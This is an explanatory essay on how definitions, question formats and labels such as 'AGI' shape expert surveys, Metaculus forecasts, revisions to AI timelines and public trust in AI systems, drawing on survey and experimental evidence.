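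Most people who cite the survey don't mention the later date, for FAOL. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 results: six reported only the HLMI forecast, one reported both, and 13 reported neither. He proposes combining the two questions into one forecast, with a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103, because he thinks readers will remember only one result anyway. A single forecast would stop people from choosing the date they prefer, but it would also hide how differently experts answered two similar questions.

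### Why jobs came out later than tasks

Grace and colleagues write, "We do not know what accounts for this gap in forecasts." An earlier version of their paper (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) lists several possible causes, and other answers in the surveys help test them.

Respondents may have read FAOL as a question about adoption, despite the instruction not to. Grace and colleagues thought this possible after testing the questions on people who talked through their answers aloud. Specialists make the same mistake: *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a report on forecasting methods, says that FAOL requires "economic deployment", which the definition explicitly rules out. The phrase "full automation of labor" sounds like an economy without workers, and a hurried respondent may well react to the name and skip the definition. But the 2016 respondents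 expected truck driving to become automatable in about 10 to 13 years, depending on where they had studied. That would have been extraordinarily fast for replacing the world's truck drivers, so they were probably thinking about feasibility when they answered that question, which came just before the one about FAOL.

The 2016 results count against another possible explanation, that respondents pictured physical work when they read "occupations" and mental work when they read "tasks". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) breaks down the forecasts for individual jobs by the region where respondents took their first degree. The regional forecasts ranged from 31 to 46 years for surgeons and from 80 to 124 years for AI researchers, who do almost no physical work. When the 2023 survey asked for an occupation that would be among the last to be automated,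 the largest group of answers was in computing and mathematics.

The forecast for AI researchers is also the best clue to why the wording matters. In 2016, respondents as a whole expected machines to outperform people at every task in 45 years, yet expected their own job to last about twice as long or more. The difficulty of automating every occupation can't explain that gap, because AI research is a single job. A more likely reason is that "task" suggests something short and well specified, like the laundry-folding and Lego-building that the survey asks about elsewhere, while a job also includes deciding what needs doing. Similarly, in Epoch AI's staff tests, models met most of the separate requirements but could not complete the assignments to an employee's standard.

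The order of the questions probably widened the gap. People in the FAOL group first forecast when four specific occupations would be automated, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated and forecast that too. They had therefore already thought of a hard case and estimated a date for it when they reached the FAOL question. AI Impacts could test this by asking people in the HLMI group to name the hardest task they can think of before they answer. Some evidence suggests that they don't think of such tasks unprompted. In 2023, researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, three years longer than they expected it to take to outperform people at every task. This is only suggestive, since such problems may not count as tasks that human workers can do.

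Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption". If respondents took that assumption seriously, they would give FAOL a lower probability, because that forecast includes the chance of a catastrophe. But a catastrophe would have to be very likely to explain the gap between the two forecasts. Suppose the FAOL group agreed with the HLMI group about what happens if science continues, and so gave FAOL at least a 50% chance by 2047 in that case. For their overall forecast to be 20%, they would have to believe that science had at most a 40% chance (0.20 ÷ 0.50) of avoiding major disruption until then. Such widespread pessimism is hard to believe, because most respondents in 2023 thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones.

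Inattention must play some part. The 2016 survey took about 12 minutes, and respondents who had studied in Asia put the automation of AI research five years after the automation of all jobs. But carelessness alone would scatter the answers in both directions, and FAOL came out more than sixty years later every time. Most likely, quick readers responded to what the words "task", "occupation" and "labor" brought to mind, and the preceding questions about jobs then pushed the FAOL dates even later.

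### Asking for a date or for a probability

The two answer formats also produce different forecasts, even when the definition is the same. In 2023, the 50% date for HLMI was 17 years away (2040) in the fixed-probabilities format and 34 years away (2057) in the fixed-years format. AI Impacts gives both formats equal weight because it doesn't know which is more accurate.

A separate team found the same effect in a 2019 survey of 296 researchers (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022, *Forecasting AI Progress*). Those asked to name a date gave timelines 57% shorter than those asked to give a probability, a difference that would turn a 40-year forecast into one of about 17 years.

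Both formats ask for points on the same probability curve. Someone who thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years should answer "20 years" when asked how long until the chance reaches 50%, and "50%" when asked how likely it is within 20 years. In 2023, the median answers to those questions were 20 years and 30%.

The answer format affects forecasts about specific jobs as well as broad questions about machine intelligence. The 2023 survey asked when machines would be able to do the job of a retail salesperson. In the fixed-years format, the median respondent gave this a 50% chance by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities format, about 85% of respondents put the 50% date in 2043 or earlier. Anyone comparing two AI forecasts therefore needs to know the answer format as well as the definition.

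Some changes in wording move forecasts surprisingly little. Zhang and colleagues asked about "human-level machine intelligence", which requires machines to do only 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. They abbreviated it to HLMI, the same abbreviation the 2016 survey used for its stricter definition. An easier target should come sooner, but the 50% date for the easier definition was 2060, against 2058 for the stricter one when they analysed the 2016 survey in the same way. They also asked 49 people from the 2016 survey the original question again, and that group's date moved from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people the shift could be chance. Respondents may react strongly when "tasks" becomes "occupations" but barely notice the difference between "every task" and "90% of tasks", even though that difference could matter enormously in practice.

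Real changes of opinion still show up when the wording stays the same. In 2023, even the question format that yields later dates gave a forecast of 34 years until HLMI, down from 37 years for both formats combined in 2022. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. Because AI Impacts reuses almost identical questions, the trend in its HLMI dates is more informative than any single date.

These experiments show that definitions and answer formats can move expert forecasts by decades, but none tested the effect of marketing language, such as calling a chatbot "AGI". AI Impacts asked about "high-level machine intelligence", a term companies don't use to sell products, and gave every respondent a definition. To test labels, researchers could give two groups of experts the same definition, headed "AGI" for one group and something neutral for the other, and compare their forecast dates. Experts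 might ignore the heading even if laypeople would not.

### Describing the capability first

A survey can describe what AI systems can do in some future year and ask what would follow, rather than ask when a named kind of AI will arrive. METR (2025) tried this in a small pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters" (people with an outstanding record of accurate predictions), who were asked what they expected under several hypothetical scenarios.

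A much larger study followed, with many of its researchers from the same institute. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, described three levels of AI capability for 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It handles half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
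- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms all freelance software engineers and paralegals, and can cut years of research to months or days.

A capability counted only if an AI system could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do now. Like respondents to the AI Impacts surveys, participants were told that the scenarios described capabilities, not adoption. They spent an average of eight hours on the survey, so hasty reading is much less of a worry than in a 12-minute one.

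The final sample included 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals (the "AI experts"), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Economists on average gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Participants then forecast the US economy twice, first overall and then on the assumption that a given scenario had come true. These are the median forecasts of annual growth in economic output for 2045–2049:

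| Group | Overall forecast | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% |

In the rapid scenario, economists also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. These would be large changes, but the United States has seen similar levels before. The median forecasts are far below the explosive growth that some theorists predict, even though the scenario describes machines that many people would call AGI.

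Karger and colleagues then measured where the experts' disagreement came from. Experts differed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how quickly it would arrive, and they differed more within each group than between groups. For example, two economists might both expect 2.5% growth without rapid AI progress and 3.5% with it. If one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 30%, their overall forecasts differ by only 0.2 percentage points. If both instead give it a 20% chance, but one expects it to bring 3% growth and the other 8%, their forecasts differ by a full point. A survey limited to AGI dates would have missed most of the experts' disagreement.

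The scenarios don't remove every disagreement about capability, because they describe AI in 2030 and the long-run forecasts are for 2050. Two economists who accept the same 2030 scenario may expect very different machines twenty years later. Some of the measured disagreement about economic effects may therefore be disagreement about later progress. The sample is also small and select. The researchers invited 4,866 experts and about 3% completed the survey, including only two of the "well-known" economists in the final sample. The experts answered between October 2025 and February 2026, before most of this year's advances, so the 14% for rapid progress is probably out of date.

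Even when a survey uses detailed scenarios, its results can mislead if they are reported as answers to a different question. The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular expert panel, LEAP, and asked its members what percentage of the panel would choose each of three similar scenarios as the best match for 2030. It then announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the expected share of the panel choosing a scenario is different from the probability of that scenario. Someone who is certain that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid" and 70% will choose "moderate" should answer 30% for "rapid", even though they are sure that most of the panel won't choose it. The institute corrected its report to match the question but kept the scenario. Its *Experts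 and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey in April and May that asked the panel when "rapid AI progress" would arrive.

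## What does a forecast of "AGI" predict?

Some of the most widely quoted public forecasts of AGI come from Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast future events and see the combined estimate. Its two main AGI questions have each drawn more than 1,700 forecasters, but their titles use the terms "weakly general AI" and "general AI", not "AGI". Each question has resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether the event has happened, and these are very different from what most newspaper readers would understand by AGI.

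### The tests behind the dates

The easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), opened in January 2020. The harder one, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, followed in August 2020. Both require a single unified system to pass four tests.

| Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|
| Pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person, of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges who are trying to expose it |
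| Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader must work out what a pronoun refers to | Average at least 90% on an exam in 57 subjects, with no subject below 75% |
| Reach the 75th percentile of students in SAT mathematics, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first try |
| Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, using suitable robot hardware |

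Manifold, a site where people bet play money, has a copy of the harder question, titled *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* It can be settled by a demonstration of the system, by a ruling from a panel of the question's author and two AI experts, or by a "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system meets the criteria. A company could therefore settle the question with an announcement, but only by stating that its system passes these four tests, so Greg Brockman's remark about GPT-6 Astra, "I think we're there", would not count.

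Ethan Mollick thought in February 2026 that AI had passed three of the four easier tests, according to Blockchain.News' *Metaculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. But those are three different systems, and the question requires a single one. A newer model could surely match all three scores, but the limit on SAT exams in the training data is a bigger obstacle, because developers train on huge amounts of internet text and rarely publish a list of what it contained.

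The Turing test is also in dispute. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that it is the hardest of the four criteria because only it has opponents who adapt. Metaculus's moderators have read the criterion as requiring reasonably well-informed judges who set traps. Such a judge could ask a commercial chatbot for help with a chemical weapon and identify it by its refusal. To pass, a company would have to build a version that seems human, which few customers want. The question could therefore stay open for years after AI is able to pass.

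The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge looks like less of a barrier than it did in February, given Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 and Slay the Spire, but neither result shows that Astra could explore the game within the time limit.

Current models have probably passed the harder question's two written tests, which researchers designed for much weaker systems. The likely obstacles are the model car and the long Turing test. Metaculus has a separate question on the Turing test alone, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), and in a 2025 forecast the community expected an AI to pass it in May 2029.

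Requiring a pass on every test also makes the forecast date later. If a forecaster gives each of four tests an 85% chance of being publicly passed by the end of 2027, and treats them as independent, the chance that all four are passed by then is 0.85⁴, or about 52%.

### Do forecasters read the criteria?

Critics of the two questions suspect that many forecasters read the title and then forecast when their own idea of AGI will arrive, because the community's dates seem too early for anyone who has taken the refusals and the SAT restriction seriously. They also object that every test is short, so a system could pass them all and still fail at a job that lasts weeks. Defenders answer that one system able to do four such different things would have to be fairly general, so the written test would be close to the popular idea of AGI. Carelessness among a few commenters also doesn't prove that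 the median forecaster is careless.

Another Metaculus forecast gives the critics some support. In October 2025, the community's median forecasts put weakly general AI in October 2027 and the first superintelligent AI 32.8 months later, in about July 2030. But the median date for general AI, which requires a machine that can pass exams and assemble a model car, was June 2033, about three years after superintelligence. Adding medians is only a rough check, and far fewer people answered the superintelligence question (332, against about 1,800 for general AI). Still, superintelligence should not arrive three years before general AI, which suggests that at least some forecasters were responding to the labels rather than the definitions. In 2026, the same calculation put superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before general AI.

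A Manifold market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, shows the confusion more clearly. Its creator quoted the Metaculus date but said the market would be settled by whether industry experts agreed that weak AGI had been reached. One trader bet against it because of the Atari game "Montezuma's revenge" and the need for a unified system, though the experts didn't have to consider either. Another refused to bet because industry experts are biased, in their view. The market's 29% probability therefore mixed forecasts about an Atari game with forecasts about what experts would say.

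### How a newspaper gets to "AGI by 2027"

On the Metaculus page that gave November 2030 for general AI, the median for weakly general AI was 3 September 2027. A journalist could drop the qualifier and report this as "Forecasters expect AGI by 2027". Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) described the same four easier tests as the definition of "first AGI", with a forecast of 2036, and told readers that the tests fell short of full human-level intelligence. Metaculus now calls the target "weakly general AI", but its question about superintelligence refers to "a (weak) AGI", and the Manifold market has "weak AGI" in its title.

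The forecast in that headline is about somebody showing that one program can hold a conversation, work out what pronouns refer to, do school mathematics and explore an old video game. A reader of the headline would probably imagine a machine that could do most people's work. The harder question comes closer to that idea, but it doesn't test whether a system can do a whole job either.

Some forecasts include no test of whether they came true. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026), an annual review of the field, makes predictions and grades them a year later. The last of this year's nine predictions is "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that it is the only one without a definition, so nobody knows what would make it wrong. This matters because the review's grading is otherwise fairly strict. It marked two of last year's ten predictions as correct, five as partly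 correct and three as wrong, and it requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them.

Lee compares this with a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, answered in April and May. The survey defined AGI as a system that outperforms the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person costs. The panel's median date was 2050. Because the other forecast didn't define AGI, nobody can say how much of the 23-year gap between the two comes from different expectations.

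### Forecasting what a company will say

Metaculus has also asked whether companies will claim to have AGI. One question asked whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of the model's release, and it resolved "no". In October 2025, forecasters gave a 1% chance that a major laboratory would claim during that year to have developed AGI. These questions are easier to settle than the ones about ability, but the answers depend on a company's contracts, lawyers and marketing plans as well as on its model.

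Suppose a forecaster gives a new model a 10% chance of passing a demanding test of general ability. The forecaster thinks the company would call the model AGI 60% of the time if it passed and 20% of the time if it failed. The chance that the company calls the model AGI is then 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 24%. If the company makes that claim, the probability that the model can pass rises from 10% to 25% (0.06 ÷ 0.24).

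Now suppose the company renegotiates a contract that had made the word expensive to use, and would now apply the word to a failing model 40% of the time. The chance of hearing the claim rises to 42%, although the model is the same. Hearing it should then raise the forecaster's estimate only from 10% to 14%. Forecasters should therefore learn less from a label when companies use it more freely.

A third kind of question depends on whether somebody will accept the label. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* resolves "no" if its creator feels comfortable applying the term "AGI" to whatever system settles the harder Metaculus question. The price for "too weak" was 76%, but very few people had traded.

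Even a question about a company's claims needs careful wording. If Metaculus had asked whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, forecasters would have argued over whether the personal opinion the company's president gave at a press briefing counted as a claim by OpenAI.

### Did the Astra launch move the dates?

If labels move forecasts, the Metaculus medians should have come closer soon after the launch on 3 September 2026.

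| When | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | – | 4 April 2030 |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| July or October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |
| After 10 November 2026 | – | 15 April 2030 |

After June, the median forecast date for general AI moved more than two years earlier. Records conflict on whether the November 2030 median dates from 26 July or 26 October, so it is unclear whether the shift came before the launch. July seems more likely, because forecasts from the same date as that median put a quarter of the probability for weakly general AI before 23 September 2026. By late October, that day had passed with the question still open, though forecasts that nobody had updated could still have put that much probability before it. If July is right, most of the shift came before anyone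 at OpenAI said "AGI era", and the median then moved only about seven months in the period that included the launch.

Exact dates wouldn't show what moved the forecasts either. OpenAI published Astra's scores along with the talk of AGI, so a forecaster who changed their estimate on 4 September might have been responding to the scores or the talk. The factors Metaculus users have listed beside the harder question include reliable long chains of agent actions, chip export controls and the AI Futures Project's November update, but a company's announcement of AGI is not among the leading ones.

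The earlier movement is more informative. During 2025, while companies were selling "agents", the forecast date for general AI moved more than three years further away. It has since returned to within eleven days of where it stood in early 2025. The date would not have moved this way if forecasters had simply followed the marketing.

### What made forecasters change their minds

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress then accelerates sharply (an "intelligence explosion"). According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median date had moved to 2028 before publication. The team kept 2027 in the title because it was still his single most likely year and because changing it would have been "annoying".

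The group has since revised its dates in both directions. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had, largely because the team now expected less help from AI along the way. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and the pair later raised that figure to 75%.

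In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought the dates forward again. It forecasts the "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because he now thought METR's time horizons were doubling every four months rather than every 5.5. He also made a more subjective change, cutting the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), barely changed the dates but added two kinds of evidence, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers.

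Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had reasoned in much the same way after the release of GPT-5. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) noted that METR's time horizons had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 210 days historically. Progress had sped up, but without the very large jump he had thought possible. His argument is about the length of programming tasks, although the title refers to AGI.

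The largest revision came on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which forecasts two milestones. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" is good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The forecasters all now think the first will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development, and they give the second a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo expected the first milestone soonest, and he gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

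Their biggest reason was a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a multiplicative scale, AI's share of that doubling is 2^0.8, or a speed-up of about 1.7 times. In the group's August model, the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November was under 4%, even with Kokotajlo's aggressive settings. The group then extrapolated several trends, most of which reached the Superhuman AI Researcher between early 2027 and mid-2028.

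Three days later, Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, announced a similar change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). He now expects AI as good as the best humans at AI research within a couple of years, and AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. He cites the METR report and the companies' own records of how they use AI. At OpenAI, the top tenth of researchers by usage went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day to over $7,000 during the summer. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research work, up from under 1% in February. Patel was also impressed that an OpenAI system had solved a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics in 88 hours.

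Neither forecast depends on anyone calling a product AGI. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) even rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could already automate white-collar work, because it lacks basic abilities to learn on the job. But some of the evidence is weaker than the phrase "measured progress" suggests. Much of it came from inside the companies, and the claim that Claude "leads" a quarter of the research has the same problem as claims about "AGI", because "leads" is undefined.

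*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) disputes the weakest of these numbers, the AI speed-up that Anthropic staff reported by emoji in informal polls, which reached 12 times in October. Tadepalli had earlier used a more cautious figure of seven times to explain METR's estimate. He then calculated that, if that figure were true, Anthropic should prefer firing 98% of its researchers to giving up its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about such trades, the median answer was 40% of headcount, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. He suspects a framing effect, since people who happily say "12 times" might balk at "1,100% more productive". He adds that Anthropic probably gave its more productive researchers extra computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration separately from any help from AI.

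These objections weaken the case for 2027, but they concern the quality of a measurement. A complaint from Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, bears more directly on labels. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he asks why anyone needed METR to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months about their pace. This implies that many forecasters had been discounting the companies' statements and changed their forecasts only when an outside group checked.

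Forecasters may have discounted these labels too much. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had predicted much slower progress than occurred, AI experts somewhat slower, and company leaders slightly faster. Developments that the leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, so the result favors his earlier view, although he also rates his own forecasts as too slow. His finding is evidence against the idea that hype led forecasters in general to expect too much, but it doesn't rule out an effect of labels, because forecasters might have predicted even slower progress without them.

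### The same dates, different events

Mowshowitz lists six things that people may mean by their "timelines", from the first system with a given ability to the death of everyone on Earth. A forecast of "superintelligence in 2027" is nearly as vague. Mowshowitz uses "superintelligence" for a system that can automate AI research, Tadepalli uses it for Top-Expert-Dominating AI, and the AI Futures Project, in its December model, reserved it for AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project claimed in the title of its November update that the intelligence explosion "will happen in 2027 after all", but in the text it wrote "likely" and assumed no deliberate slowdown.

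Patel brought Kokotajlo together with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind with longer timelines, for *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil's median for the full automation of work in general is 2040, while the AI Futures Project's 2027 date is for automating AI research. The 13-year gap doesn't measure how much they disagree, because the two dates are for different milestones, as with HLMI and FAOL in the expert surveys.

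| Forecasts compared | Apparent gap | What they disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: weakly general AI in September 2027, general AI in November 2030 | 3 years | Words: one community, two sets of tests |
| Benaich: "AGI 2027"; LEAP: AGI in 2050 | 23 years | Unclear, since Benaich gives no definition |
| Lifland and colleagues: Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027; Erdil: full automation in 2040 | 13 years | Partly words: the milestones differ |
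| Lifland and colleagues: Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027; Mowshowitz: under 50% | Modest | The world: same milestone and year |
| Kokotajlo: over 50% for an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029; Erdil: about 20% | At least 30 points | The world: same milestone and deadline |

Erdil traces the last disagreement to the "software-only singularity", in which a company with fixed computing power and roughly fixed data uses its AI to find better methods, then repeats the process with the improved AI. In theory, this could fit perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Erdil gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years because he thinks there is little evidence for such a long feedback loop. Kokotajlo thinks it is more likely than not, and expects today's weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, to disappear quickly once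 AI runs the research.

The METR report can't settle this because, as Tadepalli points out, it is about how fast AI is speeding up AI research, while people with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to superhuman ability at everything else. Other fields may need data that a company can gather only slowly, in the real world. Someone who already believed in that bottleneck could accept every figure in the report without changing their predicted date for superintelligence.

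Despite his longer timeline, Erdil still predicts that by the end of 2027 there will be AI that can beat any video game on Steam (a large online games store) and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

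## Do labels change what the public believes?

Labels ought to influence the public more than forecasters, because most people never see the definitions that forecasters can look up. Researchers have tested this by describing the same kind of system in different words and comparing people's reactions. Several found that advanced-sounding terms made people trust a system less. The most detailed recent experiment found that human-like wording made little difference.

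A label could change how capable people think a system is, how far they trust it, and how strictly they want governments to control it. These views don't have to change together. Someone who becomes convinced that a model can outthink them might take its advice more readily, or might want it banned.

### Changing a single word

Markus Langer and colleagues (2022) used ten terms for the same kind of decision-making software in two experiments, with 397 and 622 people. The choice of term changed how complex people thought the software was and how much they trusted it. According to the technology news site Tech Monitor, people saw "artificial intelligence" as less trustworthy and less fair than the alternatives, and "statistical model" as the most trustworthy and the fairest. The differences in ratings of the procedure's fairness were not statistically significant. The task the software performed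 affected people's opinions more than its name did.

Chacon, Montecino and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems*, also measured whether people acted on advice. They used a standard measure called the weight of advice, which is how far someone moves from their first estimate toward the adviser's:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

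Among 568 people, those told that advice came from an "algorithm" were more likely to follow it than those told it came from a "chatbot". This held for both objective tasks, like predicting share prices, and subjective ones, like judging romantic attraction. The weight a person gives to advice is how far they move towards it, as a fraction of the gap between their first answer and the advice. Someone who first predicts a share price of $100, hears advice of $120 and settles on $108 gives the advice a weight of 8 ÷ 20, or 0.4.

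Ragot and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of wordings on public perception toward Artificial Intelligence*, studied how words related to AI affect anxiety. They gathered the words in a preliminary study of 705 people, then tested them on 552 others. People felt better about "computers" than about "robots" or "new technologies".

*Software Program, Bot, or Artificial Intelligence?* (Shank, Burns and colleagues, 2020), a small rating study, comes closest to testing the effect of the word "agent". In it, 59 Americans rated 25 technology labels. On a scale from 0 to 4 for acting independently and intentionally, "a software agent" scored 1.87 and "a software program" scored 1.49. On scales from −4 to 4, the agent scored much lower for goodness (0.68 against 1.46) and about the same for power (0.67 against 0.76). The word "agent" therefore suggested more independence but not more power. Participants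 rated many labels in a row, which may have exaggerated the differences. "Software agent" was also the least familiar of the 25 terms, and companies have since spent heavily on making the word "agent" familiar to the public.

All four studies suggest that a company may lose trust by choosing a more impressive name. The name could still lead people to overestimate the product's abilities, because people can believe a system is clever and still distrust it.

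### Human-like wording in whole articles

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested seven or eight pages of reading instead of a single term. Between January and May 2026 they collected responses from 900 people in the United States, each of whom read one of five packets of articles:

- Two packets covered language models. They contained the same three articles, one set in human-like wording and the other in plain wording.
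- Two packets did the same for recommendation systems, the software that suggests films or products.
- A "Doomsday" packet contained unedited excerpts about catastrophic risks from AI.

To make the wording more human-like, the researchers used verbs associated with people and presented the software as acting by itself. When a model suddenly became good at arithmetic, for example, the human-like articles described this as "an epiphany" and the plain ones as an improvement in accuracy.

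Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether people could lose control of it, whether it will replace human workers, how much safety testing can achieve, and whether AI is good for society. The researchers then excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right, which left 815 people.

The study measured the effect of wording by subtracting one group's average change from the other's. This matters because the groups sometimes differed before reading anything. When asked whether AI is good for society, the group that would read human-like articles about language models started at an average of 2.20 on a five-point scale, and the group that would read plain ones started at 1.84. Both averages then rose by 0.13. Comparing only the final answers would have suggested that wording had a large effect, but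 the estimated effect is zero.

An ordinary significance test can't distinguish between wording that has no effect and a study too small to find one. Hou and colleagues therefore used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. Here the hypotheses were that wording had no effect and that it had some effect, typically up to about an eighth of the answer scale. A factor of 8 in favour of no effect means the results are eight times as likely under that hypothesis as under the other. Someone who began with even odds would then put the chance of no effect at 8 ÷ 9, or 89%. Hou and colleagues treat factors between ⅓ and 3 as inconclusive.

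| Belief | Factor favouring no effect: language-model articles | Both kinds of article |
|---|---|---|
| AI will match human doctors in 10–20 years | 2.1 | 4.9 |
| AI will match human teachers in 10–20 years | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| I would rather have an AI manage my treatment | 6.7 | 6.2 |
| People may lose control of AI | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| Testing can make AI safer | 3.1 | 8.0 |
| AI is good for society | 6.6 | 8.2 |

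With both kinds of article combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other, teachers' competence. Hou and colleagues cite two earlier experiments with broadly similar results, one on human-like descriptions of AI products and the other on calling a car's AI "trustworthy" or "reliable".

The Doomsday packet changed people's minds. The average rating of AI's effect on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85, a tenth of the scale (Bayes factor about 147,000), and confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points. For this packet, Hou and colleagues only compared answers before and after, without a control group. But the other four groups became slightly more positive on both questions, so answering a second time does not alone explain the fall.

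The result for fear of losing control was inconclusive, but this before-and-after method probably understates the packet's effect on it. The second survey used more extreme statements than the first, such as the claim that people may no longer be able to turn off advanced AI, and average agreement fell in every group. It fell by only 0.14 points among Doomsday readers, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 points in the other groups.

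On the same question, the subject of the article mattered more than its wording. Agreement fell by an average of 0.35 points among people who read about language models and 0.72 points among those who read about recommendation systems. That 0.37-point gap is about three times the difference that human-like wording made among readers of the language-model articles.

Reading about the dangers of AI did not make people think it was more capable. The share of Doomsday readers who expected AI to match doctors fell slightly, from 35% to 31%, which could be due to chance. Evidently, people's alarm about AI can change without a similar change in how capable they think it is.

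### How far the null result reaches

The evidence for no effect is weakest on the beliefs most relevant to inflated labels. For language models, both questions about AI's future competence gave inconclusive results. The share of people who expected AI to match teachers rose from 30% to 34% after the human-like articles and barely changed after the plain ones. This could easily be chance. The result narrowly missed the usual 5% significance threshold (p = 0.052), and even with no real effects, 13 independent comparisons would have a 49% chance (1 − 0.95¹³) of producing at least one result below that threshold. Still, the experiment can't rule out that human-like wording makes language models seem a little more capable.

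The experiment also provides weaker evidence about small effects than about moderate ones. When Hou and colleagues repeated the analysis assuming typical effects half as large, only two of the 13 outcomes for language models gave a factor above 3 in favour of no effect. Small effects can matter when millions of people read the same kind of article. If human-like wording changed the mind of one reader in 100, it would have affected about four of the 366 people who read it in this study, but 2.5 million people in a country with 250 million adults.

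This experiment covered one sitting that took 38 minutes on average, but most people see phrases like "the model thinks" many times a week. Repeated exposure might gradually strengthen the effect, or people might stop noticing the metaphor. Researchers would have to follow the same people for months to find out.

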